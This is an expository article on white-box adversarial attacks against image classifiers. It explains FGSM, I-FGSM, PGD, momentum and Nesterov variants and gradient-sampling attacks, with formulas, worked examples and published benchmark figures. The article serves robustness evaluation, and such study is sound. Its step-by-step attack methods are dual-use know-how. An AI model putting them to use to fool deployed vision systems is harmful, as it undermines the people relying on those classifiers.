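# Averaging past gradients in white-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers

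## White-box attacks and why a single gradient can mislead

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute how its output responds to every pixel. Researchers run such attacks mostly to test how many pictures a model still classifies correctly under them.

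White-box attacks usually rely on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's error grows as each pixel changes. An iterative attack computes the gradient, moves the image a little, and repeats. Each gradient is exact only at the point where it was computed, so since 2017 several attacks have chosen each move using a weighted average of the gradients from earlier steps. This section starts with the plain attacks because they are the baseline for measuring any gain from averaging.

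### The optimisation problem and the sign attacks

Let f be the classifier, x an image, y its correct label and δ the change that the attacker adds. The loss L rises as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label; the common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. The attacker tries to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

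The L∞ norm on the right is the largest change to any one pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget. The changed image's pixels must also stay in the valid range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this maximisation as the inner half of a larger problem. The outer half, adversarial training, adjusts the model's parameters to make the worst-case loss small, so attackers and defenders must solve the same maximisation.

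Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step answer, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They replaced the loss near x by its tangent plane, so that a change δ raises it by the sum of slope times change over all pixels. Within the budget, that sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own slope:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

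The predicted rise is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. It grows with the number of pixels, so changes too small to see can together produce a large rise. The answer is exact for logistic regression and approximate for a deep network. The approximation was good enough to make one network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, misclassify 89.4% of the altered images at ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

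The iterative form, I-FGSM, comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, who called it the basic iterative method. It takes many sign steps of a small size α and clips each pixel back into the budget after every step:

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\big)\big\},\qquad x_0 = x .$$

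They changed each pixel's value by 1 per step, on the 0 to 255 scale, and stopped after the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is 20 for ε = 16.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack since Mądry and colleagues, has nearly the same update:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{S}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\big)\big),$$

where Π projects onto the allowed set S. Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. Under the L∞ norm the projection is the same clipping as before, so the difference lies in the starting point. PGD begins at a random point near x and I-FGSM at x itself, as Liu and Tsang (2020), in *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients*, point out. Usage is loose, though, and some authors write PGD for a run that starts at the clean image.

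Small repeated steps do much better than one large one. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), which added momentum to I-FGSM to create MI-FGSM, tested attacks on the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 using images it had classified correctly. FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of them and I-FGSM on all. The tangent plane evidently stops describing the loss well before the edge of the budget. Many networks are piecewise linear functions, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on different linear pieces, with significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

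One reason to use only the sign of each slope is that raw slopes can be too small to change the image much. Liu and Tsang found that most raw slopes on MNIST lie between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, while pixel values range from 0 to 1. Rescaling the raw gradients does not remove the advantage of the sign. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) tuned the step size of each method separately and attributed the success of sign steps over raw gradients to their changing more pixels and reaching the edge of the budget sooner. However, taking signs discards the relative size of the slopes. A pixel with a slope of 0.001 moves as far as one with a slope of 1, even though the signs of small slopes are the easiest to get wrong.

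### Measures of strength and cost

The unit of computation for these attacks is the gradient evaluation, which is one forward and one backward pass through the model. Each step of I-FGSM or PGD uses one. Some papers use "query" for the same thing, although a white-box attacker has direct access to the model and doesn't need to query it.

A restart runs the attack again on the same image from another starting point, and the attack succeeds if any run does. Restarts multiply the computation, so a fair comparison fixes the product of restarts and steps per run. In *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) allowed 2,000 evaluations per image and found that the split between steps and restarts mattered considerably. Plain PGD did best with 20 to 400 steps and 5 to 100 restarts. The number of restarts alone can change measured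 accuracy by several points. In Liu and Tsang's tables, an adversarially trained MNIST model keeps 92.79% accuracy on average against a single 200-step PGD run, and 89.49% against 50 restarts of 200 steps.

The success rate is the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies, and its meaning depends on which images the attacker starts with. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, used only ImageNet pictures that all their models had classified correctly, so the attack caused every misclassification counted in those tests. Other papers attack the whole test set, so the model's ordinary errors also count as successes.

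Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly both before and after an attack. Strictly, an image should count only if no permitted change can make the model misclassify it. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) explains that this can't be checked in general for a deep network, so evaluators run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Evaluators want strong attacks because a weak one misses more of these examples and makes the model look safer than it is.

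One ImageNet model classifies 77.48% of clean images correctly, and 58.15% after a PGD attack. The attack's success rate is about 25% if we count only the images the model classified correctly before the attack, and about 42% if we count all images, including those it had already misclassified.

Against the defended models in the same study, PGD's successful attacks took a median of two or three steps out of a limit of 1,000, and nearly all the computing went into images on which it never succeeded. A better step direction can therefore help only with the minority of images that have an adversarial example that plain sign steps fail to find. Changing the direction alone should lower measured robust accuracy only modestly on most models.

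### Where one gradient goes wrong

The loss can vary rapidly over tiny distances. *SmoothGrad* (2017), a paper on visualising which pixels a classifier relies on, followed the partial derivatives for a single pixel along a very short line in image space and found that they fluctuated strongly, although the image hardly changed. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) compared gradients at neighbouring inputs and found that depth makes this worse. The gradients resembled brown noise, in which neighbouring values stay close, in a network with one hidden layer, but white noise, in which neighbouring values are uncorrelated, in deep feedforward networks. The correlation fell as 1/2^L with the number of layers L, to about a thousandth at ten layers. An attacker who steps a short distance along such a gradient may reach a point where the slope has a different sign.

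Wu and colleagues applied the idea to attacks on ordinarily trained classifiers. Their evidence concerns transfer, the success of an adversarial example on a model other than the one it was made for, and may not carry over to white-box attacks. For one plot, they split the gradient of one network, ResNet-34, into a smooth part, averaged over the neighbourhood of the image, and the remainder. On a second network, only moves along the smooth part changed the prediction easily, but on ResNet-34 itself, small moves along either part were enough. The rough remainder is therefore noise when the target is another model, but a white-box attacker can use it. It harms a white-box attack only when it changes too quickly for the attack's steps to follow.

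A second hazard is the small local maximum, a point where every short move lowers the loss even though much higher losses are possible elsewhere within the perturbation budget. Dong and colleagues argued that I-FGSM easily gets stuck in such poor maxima because it greedily follows the current gradient. Measurements by Mądry and colleagues suggest otherwise. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and continued each run until the loss levelled off. The runs ended at many different maxima, about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. This held for both normally and adversarially trained networks. If most maxima are about equally high, escaping from one does little to increase the loss.

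They concede, however, that the runs cannot exclude isolated higher maxima that gradient steps rarely reach. Runs that reach similar losses can also end in different classifications, because a small difference in loss can be enough to move an image across the decision boundary. The three points that 50 restarts gained on the MNIST model came from running the same attack from different starting points. Schwinn and colleagues also observed that MNIST models trained adversarially with a fast one-step attack had less regular loss surfaces than models trained with PGD. Small local maxima are therefore best regarded as a problem of particular models, and a test on one kind of model is weak evidence about another.

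Steps of fixed size can oscillate even when the loss is perfectly smooth. Suppose an attack changes two pixels in steps of ε/4, and the loss peaks where the first pixel has changed by 1.5ε, which is outside the budget, and the second by 0.1ε. The first pixel reaches ε after four steps and stays there, because the projection returns it each time. The second moves from 0 to 0.25ε, which overshoots the peak, so the slope reverses and the next step returns the pixel to 0, where the cycle starts again. Every gradient is correct, but taking its sign turns a nearly zero slope into a full step. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes the sign step as an ordinary gradient step whose size depends on the current gradient, and notes that such a rule can fail to converge even on convex problems.

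Doldo and colleagues often found this behaviour in real attacks. On one CIFAR-10 model (CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes), one run began to alternate between two points after 845 steps, and another entered a loop of four points after 934. They then stopped each run at the first repeated point, which reduced gradient evaluations by about 90% on four of five ImageNet models without changing robust accuracy. On two of their four CIFAR-100 models, the reduction was below 2%, so most runs there had not begun to repeat after 1,000 steps. A deterministic attack that starts from the clean image and uses a fixed step size must eventually repeat itself because it can reach only a finite set of positions (nine values per pixel at α = ε/4), but with thousands of pixels this can take a very long time.

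Averaging is only one possible way to prevent overshoot. Doldo and colleagues mention that momentum could prevent the cycles. *WITCHcraft* (2019) draws a random step size for every pixel at every step, so the attack does not easily swing between two fixed points. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) recommends smaller steps as the attack nears a local optimum and adds that the best fixed step size depends greatly on the model. If a momentum attack beats a PGD attack that uses a poorly chosen fixed step size, we cannot tell whether the averaging or the step size made the difference.

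### What "noise" means here

In an ordinary trained network, the same parameters and image give the same gradient every time, apart from rounding on some hardware. The early stopping described above depends on this, because a run that returns to an earlier point must then repeat the same path forever. Papers on these attacks often call gradients noisy, which wrongly suggests that they are random.

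Most authors use the word to mean roughness in space. The gradient at x differs a good deal from the gradient a short distance away, so gradients taken at random nearby points would be scattered. *SmoothGrad* and Wu and colleagues use the word this way. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) likewise defines its "gradient variance" over the neighbourhood of one input.

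*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) computed the average size of the input gradient in each batch of CIFAR-10 images and its relative variation between batches. It reports a variation of 0.345 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, 0.268 for DenseNet-121 and 0.247 for ResNet-18, and takes this as evidence that ViT-B/16 has noisier local gradients. The inference is doubtful because a model could have a smooth loss around every image and still score high if some images have steeper slopes than others. Gradients become truly random when a randomised defence alters the input or the network anew at each pass.

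For a deterministic model, computing the gradient twice at the same point gives the same result, so an average can improve on a single gradient only if it includes gradients from different points.

### Averaging the gradients already computed

The direct way to get different points is to sample them. Wu and colleagues add small random shifts ξ to the image and average the resulting gradients, which estimates the nonlocal gradient

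$$G_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\nabla_x L(f(x+\xi),y)\big],\qquad \xi \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

This equals the gradient of a smoothed loss, in which each point takes the average value of its surroundings. The typical sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, but every sample requires a gradient evaluation. If the width σ is too small, the bumps in the loss remain, and if it is too large, the smoothed loss differs too much from the one under attack. On the 0 to 255 scale, the best width was about 15 for one network and 20 for another.

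An iterative attack has already paid for gradients at many different points, namely its own earlier positions. Reusing them costs next to nothing. Schwinn and colleagues combine the two ideas in their attack, DSNGD, which takes one shifted sample per step and averages over the history. The simplest average of this kind is the exponential moving average. With $g_t$ for the gradient at step t and μ for the decay factor,

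$$m_t = \mu\,m_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\,g_t ,$$

and the attack steps along the sign of $m_t$ instead of $g_t$. At μ = 0.9 the newest gradient has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, then 8.1%, and so on. At μ = 0 the attack is plain PGD. Some attacks leave out the factor 1 − μ and keep a running sum, which changes the scale of the result but not the sign of any pixel.

Suppose a pixel's true slope is 1 and each gradient estimates it with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 3. A moving average with a long history has the variance of a single gradient multiplied by (1 − μ)/(1 + μ). At μ = 0.9 that factor is 1/19, so the average is as accurate as the mean of 19 independent gradients.

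| Estimate of the slope | Standard deviation | Correct sign | Net progress per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 3.00 | 63% | 26% |
| Mean of nine gradients | 1.00 | 84% | 68% |
| Moving average, μ = 0.9 | 0.69 | 93% | 85% |

The last column subtracts the share of pixels moving the wrong way from the share moving the right way, assuming that all pixels are alike. This partly explains why PGD works at all on rough surfaces, since the loss still increases, though slowly, when barely more than half the signs are correct.

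The example probably overstates the benefit of averaging. Many attacks run for only ten steps, and an average that starts at zero is then equivalent to about nine independent gradients rather than 19. The noise in successive gradients is also probably not independent, because consecutive positions are close together and share much of the same roughness. If the noise in neighbouring steps has a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, a long average at μ = 0.9 is equivalent to about seven independent gradients and gives the right sign about 81% of the time.

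Assuming a constant slope leaves out the main drawback of averaging, which is that old gradients come from old positions. At μ = 0.9 their average age is nine steps, and with steps of ε/4, nine steps in one direction are enough to carry a pixel across its whole permitted range. If the slope falls steadily and changes sign at a peak, the average keeps pushing the pixel the wrong way for about nine more steps. Averaging can therefore widen the pixel's swings around the peak. For example, with no budget limit, a step of length 1 and a smooth, symmetric peak at 0.3, a single pixel starting at 0 alternates between 0 and 1 under plain sign steps. With a moving average at μ = 0.9, it reaches both −1 and 2 within six steps. A lower decay factor shortens the lag but reduces accuracy. At μ = 0.5 the average age is one step, but the average is only as accurate as a plain mean of three independent gradients,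 and in the earlier constant-slope example it gets the sign right about 72% of the time.

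## Momentum in the iterative sign attack

The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) differs from I-FGSM only in that it steps along the sign of a running sum of gradients instead of the sign of the newest gradient. Dong and colleagues took the idea from neural network training, where momentum can carry the parameters through narrow valleys and over small humps in the loss. They hoped it would also carry an image past poor local maxima.

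### The algorithm

The attacker chooses the budget ε, the number of steps T and the decay factor μ, sets the step size to α = ε/T, and starts from the clean image with an empty sum, $g_0 = 0$. Each step then has two lines:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The L1 norm in the denominator is the sum of the absolute slopes over all pixels. At μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM. With T steps of size ε/T, no pixel can change by more than ε, so the attack needs no clipping to the budget. But a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if all its steps go the same way. With ten steps, a pixel that moves up nine times and down once ends 0.8ε above its original value.

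I-FGSM doesn't need to divide the gradient by its norm, because taking the sign discards the gradient's size. When gradients are summed, however, their size determines how much each step counts, and Dong and colleagues noticed that it varied between iterations. Much of this variation comes from the cross-entropy loss. If the model gives the correct class a probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to any class score is at most 1 − p in size. That limit is 0.001 when the model is 99.9% sure of the correct class, and 0.99 once the attack has pushed the probability down to 1%. The early steps would therefore count for almost nothing in a sum of raw gradients. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm makes its absolute entries add up to 1, so every new gradient enters the sum with the same total weight. But this also means that a tiny gradient from a nearly flat spot counts as much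 as a large one.

Writing $\hat g_k$ for the normalised gradient at step k, the sum after t steps is

$$g_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \mu^{\,t-k}\,\hat g_k .$$

At μ = 1 all the weights equal 1, so the attack adds up every normalised gradient since the start. At the tenth step, the gradients in the sum are 4.5 steps old on average.

In an example with a two-pixel image and μ = 1, the gradients (3, 1), (−1, 1) and (−2, 2) have L1 norms of 4, 2 and 4.

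| Step | Gradient | Normalised gradient | Running sum | I-FGSM moves | MI-FGSM moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) | up, up | up, up |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.75) | down, up | up, up |
| 3 | (−2, 2) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.25, 1.25) | down, up | down, up |

The first pixel reverses at the second step under I-FGSM and at the third under MI-FGSM. With steps of ε/3, it ends at −ε/3 under I-FGSM and +ε/3 under MI-FGSM, assuming the third gradient is the same in both attacks even though they are at different points by then. The delay occurs only if μ is above two thirds, because the sum for this pixel at the second step is 0.75μ − 0.5. Normalisation stops the size of a gradient from affecting the moves. If the first gradient had been a hundred times smaller, (0.03, 0.01), the table would show the same moves, but a sum of raw gradients would have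 been (−0.97, 1.01) after two steps, and the first pixel would have reversed at the second step.

### When the delay helps and when it harms

The delay helps if the first gradient matched the wider slope of the loss and the next two came from a small dip, because the pixel then crosses the dip instead of turning back. It also helps if the gradient's sign keeps flipping because the loss surface is rough.

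The delay harms the attack if the slope has reversed because the pixel has passed a real peak. Suppose that one pixel's contribution to the loss is a parabola with its peak at 0.5ε, that the attack takes ten steps of ε/10, and that the total size of the gradient stays constant. I-FGSM brings the pixel to the peak in five steps and then keeps it within one step of the peak. Under MI-FGSM with μ = 1, the uphill slopes from the first five steps outweigh the downhill slopes from the last four, so the sum stays positive and the pixel ends at ε, where its contribution is no higher than at the start.

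How much this weakens the attack depends on how many pixels have a peak inside the budget and how hard the model is to fool, since an attack only has to cross the decision boundary and can succeed with a loss well below the maximum. Momentum as Dong and colleagues defined it also keeps the step size fixed. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, observed that MI-FGSM still oscillates near a local maximum late in the run.

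### The ImageNet experiment

Dong and colleagues tested seven ImageNet models. Four had ordinary training: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152. The other three had gone through ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples made on other models as well as on the model being trained. They picked 1,000 images that the models classified correctly, drawn from 1,000 categories. The budget was 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, both iterative attacks took ten steps, and μ was 1.

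The table gives success rates in per cent for I-FGSM and then MI-FGSM. The last two columns are averages over the target models, calculated from the published results.

| Source model | White-box | Transfer to the other three undefended models | Transfer to the three defended models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 19.6 / 44.1 | 6.0 / 12.7 |
| Inception v4 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 26.6 / 55.6 | 6.5 / 15.6 |
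| Inception-ResNet v2 | 99.6 / 99.5 | 27.1 / 60.8 | 7.5 / 20.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 98.6 / 98.5 | 23.5 / 49.1 | 8.1 / 18.9 |

Transfer success rates at least roughly doubled for every source model. For adversarial images made on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4, the rate rose from 22.8% to 48.8%. White-box success rates did not rise, and on two models MI-FGSM fooled one fewer image per thousand.

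The authors write in their introduction that momentum examples have higher success rates in both white-box and black-box attacks (attacks on a model whose parameters the attacker does not know). This is true in comparison with one-step FGSM, which succeeded on 55% to 73% of images in the white-box test, but the single-model results don't support it for I-FGSM, the natural comparison. The authors are more careful later in the paper. They call MI-FGSM a strong white-box adversary "like I-FGSM" in the results section, and in the conclusion they claim an advantage over iterative attacks only for black-box use.

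The experiment could hardly have shown a large gain from momentum, because I-FGSM had missed at most 14 images in a thousand, leaving at most 1.4 points to gain. Two further tests on Inception v3, one with 1 to 10 steps and one with budgets from 1 to 40, also produced white-box curves that coincided. They add little evidence because the two attacks always take the same first step. In the second test, the number of steps grew with the budget, so the attacks had taken only one or a few steps at the smallest budgets, where success was still incomplete. Undefended models are therefore unsuitable for testing whether momentum strengthens a white-box attack. Such a test needs models on which plain sign steps often fail, such as the adversarially trained ones in the later tests of Auto-PGD.

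One white-box experiment in the same paper left slightly more room for momentum to improve on I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues attacked three undefended models at once and compared ways of combining them. When they averaged the models' losses, I-FGSM succeeded on 93.8% to 98.2% of images, depending on which three models they attacked, and momentum added between 0.6 and 3.2 percentage points. The gain was largest where I-FGSM had failed most often. When they instead averaged the logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities, I-FGSM reached at least 99.5%, a larger improvement than momentum had given, and adding momentum didn't raise it further.

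### Why momentum helps transfer

Dong and colleagues base their explanation on the observation that different models learn similar decision boundaries around an image. These boundaries still differ in detail, and a model can have small regions nearby where it errs and others do not. An attack that follows every turn of one model's gradient easily ends in such a region. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding about the rough part of a gradient, some of which cancels out when the attack sums gradients along its path.

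As the number of steps rose from 1 to 10, transfer from Inception v3 gradually fell under I-FGSM but stayed high under MI-FGSM, which gives some support to this account.

The researchers also tried values of μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Transfer rose until about μ = 1 and then fell. Above 1, old gradients weigh more than new ones. At μ = 2, the first of ten gradients has a weight of 512 and the other nine together have 511. As μ grows further, every step repeats the signs of the first, and the attack ends at the same point as FGSM. Raising μ from 0 therefore moves the attack from I-FGSM towards FGSM, and transfer was best in between. I-FGSM's transfer rate to Inception v4 was 22.8% and FGSM's was 28.2%. Later papers on transfer commonly kept μ = 1. A white-box attacker has no reason to prefer that value, since it was the best value for transfer.

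To show that momentum steadies the attack, Dong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of successive perturbations on Inception v3, averaged over the 1,000 images. For two sign steps, this is the share of pixels that move the same way minus the share that reverse. It was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM, as the construction of MI-FGSM would lead us to expect. Its ninth and tenth sums share nine gradients, so even if every gradient were unrelated, normally distributed noise, the last two moves would have a similarity of about 0.8, against 0 for I-FGSM. The measurement confirms that momentum makes the direction steadier, but doesn't show whether the steadier direction is a better one.

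Steadier directions also make the whole perturbation larger in the L2 norm, because pixels that reverse less often end further from where they started, although no pixel exceeds the budget. The authors mention this as another possible reason for the better transfer. Size may account for part of the gain but can't explain all of it, because FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full 16 and still transferred to Inception v4 on only 28.2% of images. Separating the two effects would take a comparison between perturbations of equal L2 size. The paper's experiments with an L2 budget don't provide one, because the step size there is also ε/T, so a steadier path still ends further out. In that setting, transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4 rose from 39.9% to 67.6%.

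The gain has held up in reruns. Wan and Huang (2023), in *Adversarial Attack Based on Prediction-Correction*, used 10,000 ImageNet images, almost all of which the models classified correctly before the attack. They measured transfer success from Inception v3 to Inception v4 at 24.7% for I-FGSM and 47.9% for MI-FGSM, with white-box success at 99.9% for both. Yin and colleagues used 1,000 images and found transfer rates of 27.5% for I-FGSM and 54.3% for MI-FGSM. PGD reached only 18.9% in their tests, so its random start evidently hurt transfer. In their results, the apparent benefit of momentum is 27 points over I-FGSM and 35 over PGD.

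### The NIPS 2017 competition

MI-FGSM became well known through a contest at the machine learning conference NIPS, where Dong and colleagues won both the non-targeted attack track and the targeted one, in which an attack must produce a particular wrong label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the organisers at Google Brain ran every submitted attack on 5,000 secret images, passed the results to every submitted defence, and ranked the attacks by how often they fooled the defences. The ranking therefore measured transfer, because an attack had to work on models its creators had never seen. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), which describes the winning defence, lists 91 non-targeted attacks and 65 targeted ones.

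Their non-targeted entry used ten steps and μ = 1, but it also attacked eight models through their averaged logits, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of momentum. In tests with Inception v3 as the unseen target, I-FGSM run on the best single source model fooled it on 37.8% of images. Adding momentum alone raised this to 69.8%, and attacking three models together without momentum raised it to 72.1%. Using both raised it to 87.9%. Attacking several models therefore helped about as much as momentum, though it requires a gradient from each model at every step.

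Momentum helped more against unseen defended models, which were closer to the conditions of the contest. With six source models and 20 steps, it roughly doubled the success rate on each of the three targets, for example from 18.7% to 40.3% on one version of Inception v3. Targeted attacks on these models still succeeded less than 1% of the time, even at a budget of 48.

### Looking ahead with Nesterov momentum

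Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, changed the point at which MI-FGSM computes its gradient. Their attack, NI-FGSM, first makes a provisional jump along the accumulated sum and computes the gradient there:

$$x_t^{nes} = x_t + \alpha\,\mu\, g_t,\qquad g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t^{nes}),y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t^{nes}),y)\|_1}.$$

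The real step still starts from $x_t$ and follows the sign of $g_{t+1}$. The name comes from Yurii Nesterov's 1983 accelerated gradient method, which often optimises faster than ordinary momentum. In an attack, the jump addresses the delay described above. If the accumulated direction is about to carry a pixel's value past a peak in the loss, the gradient at the point ahead has already changed sign, so the correction enters the sum some steps earlier. Each step still needs one gradient evaluation.

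The formula makes the look-ahead negligibly small. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, the gradient has 268,203 entries, and after division by the L1 norm their absolute values add up to 1. Even at the tenth step, with α = 1.6, the look-ahead would shift the average pixel value by no more than 0.00005 on the 0 to 255 scale. Since published results for NI-FGSM differ clearly from those for MI-FGSM, the code behind them probably divides by the mean absolute slope instead of the sum. This changes no signs in MI-FGSM, but it makes the look-ahead 268,203 times longer. The average shift could then reach 14, close to the whole budget of 16, and nothing in the formula keeps the look-ahead point inside the allowed set.

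Lin and colleagues report an average success rate of 93.5% against adversarially trained models that the attack had not seen, but they combined NI-FGSM with rescaled, resized and shifted copies of the image, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the look-ahead. Wan and Huang isolated it in their rerun. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, NI-FGSM reached 55.0%, seven points more than MI-FGSM. But when examples were made on four undefended models together and tested on seven defences, NI-FGSM averaged 29.5% and MI-FGSM 31.1%. The look-ahead seems to help when the target resembles the source, but not against defences. White-box success was again 99.9% for both attacks. Schwinn and colleagues provide a more informative white-box comparison, which includes PGD with Nesterov momentum as one of the baselines.

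### Momentum in the 2026 transfer benchmark

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings in February 2026. For the attacks that modify the gradient, they made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 from 1,000 images, with a budget of 16 and ten steps of 1.6. They measured success on ResNet-50, seven other models and five defences. Their published averages include ResNet-50, where nearly every iterative attack succeeds, so the table also gives the average over the other twelve targets. Success rates in the table are percentages.

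| Attack | ResNet-50 (white-box) | Average of the other twelve | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 28.7 | 30.3 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 33.1 | 38.3 |
| NI-FGSM | 100.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6 | 48.8 | 52.7 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 75.7 | 77.5 |

VMI-FGSM, the 2021 variance-tuning attack, corrects each gradient using others sampled around the image. MEF, the best gradient-based attack in the benchmark, looks for regions where the loss stays high all around the image. Both outperform MI-FGSM in the benchmark, but they also use more compute, because they need additional gradients at every step and the benchmark fixes the number of steps rather than the number of gradient evaluations.

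Momentum on its own is now a weak transfer attack, and 20 of the 27 gradient-based methods score higher. It is still used in other attacks, and Wang and colleagues use MI-FGSM as the default base for those that transform the image, change the loss, alter the source model or combine several models. One of these, which applies random transformations to the image, averages 91.2%.

Momentum made almost no difference against the adversarially trained model in the benchmark. The success rates were 40.0% for FGSM, 39.7% for I-FGSM and 40.6% for MI-FGSM. These rates include images that the model misclassified before any attack. Such models often misclassify many clean images, so the attacks probably did not cause most of the "successes".

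All six gradient-based attacks with a published average transfer success rate above 65% succeeded less often than plain I-FGSM on the source model, ResNet-50. Their success rates there ranged from 95.5% to 99.3%.

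## How the sampled-history attack works

Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradient Descent (DSNGD) reuses old gradients, as momentum does, but it computes each one at a randomly shifted copy of the image. The first version, which Schwinn and colleagues described in 2020, used several shifted copies at every step. The final version, from 2021, uses one copy per step and keeps its gradient for later steps. The attack increases the loss, as PGD does, despite the word "descent" in its name.

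### Gradient sampling

Computing gradients at random nearby points comes from work on minimising functions with kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. According to the survey *Gradient Sampling Methods for Nonsmooth Optimization* (2018), steepest descent may need very short steps near a kink and can end at a point that is not even a local minimum. The gradient sampling algorithm of Burke, Lewis and Overton therefore also computes gradients at random points within a small radius. It then finds the shortest weighted average of these gradients (the shortest vector in their convex hull) and moves in the opposite direction.

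The function h(a, b) = 10|a| + b has a kink along the line a = 0. Its gradient is (10, 1) to the right of the line and (−10, 1) to the left. If three of four sampled points fall on the right, the plain mean of the gradients is (5, 1). From the right, moving against this mean lowers h until the point crosses the kink, after which h rises. The shortest weighted average of the gradients is (0, 1), however many samples fall on each side. Moving against it is parallel to the kink and lowers h steadily.

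The algorithm checks that each step lowers the function, and it shrinks the sampling radius whenever the shortest average is close to zero. Under mild conditions, with probability one, either the function decreases without bound or every point on which the steps settle is stationary, in a sense that allows for kinks. This convergence guarantee does not apply to DSNGD, which uses a mean instead of the shortest average and takes sign steps of a fixed size without checking that they lower the function.

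The original algorithm finds the shortest average by solving a quadratic problem with one unknown per gradient. Schwinn and colleagues rejected it because explicitly computing a convex hull is infeasible in high dimensions, but the algorithm doesn't require that computation. The number of gradients it needs is a larger obstacle. The basic version needs at least one more gradient per step than there are variables, or 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image, and Schwinn and colleagues allowed only 2,000 for a whole attack. The survey also describes a variant by Curtis and Que that needs less computation. It samples a constant number of gradients per step and reuses earlier ones if their points lie within the current sampling radius. DSNGD uses its history in a similar way.

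### Averaging over random neighbours

The second ancestor is the variance-reduced attack of Wu and colleagues, which steps along the sign of the average gradient at N noisy copies of the current image:

$$G_t=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x L\big(f(x_t+\xi_i),y\big),\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi_S\big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(G_t)\big).$$

Schwinn and colleagues call such an average a sampled nonlocal gradient. As N grows, it approaches the nonlocal gradient $G_\sigma(x_t)$, the gradient of the smoothed loss

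$$L_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E_\xi\big[L(f(x+\xi),y)\big].$$

This holds because changing one pixel of x by a small amount s changes the same pixel by s in every noisy copy, so the change in the smoothed loss is the average of the changes in loss at the copies. Dividing by s and letting s approach zero turns each change into a slope, so the slope of the smoothed loss is the average of the slopes at the copies. The kinks of a piecewise linear network don't affect this argument, because a random copy lands exactly on one with probability zero.

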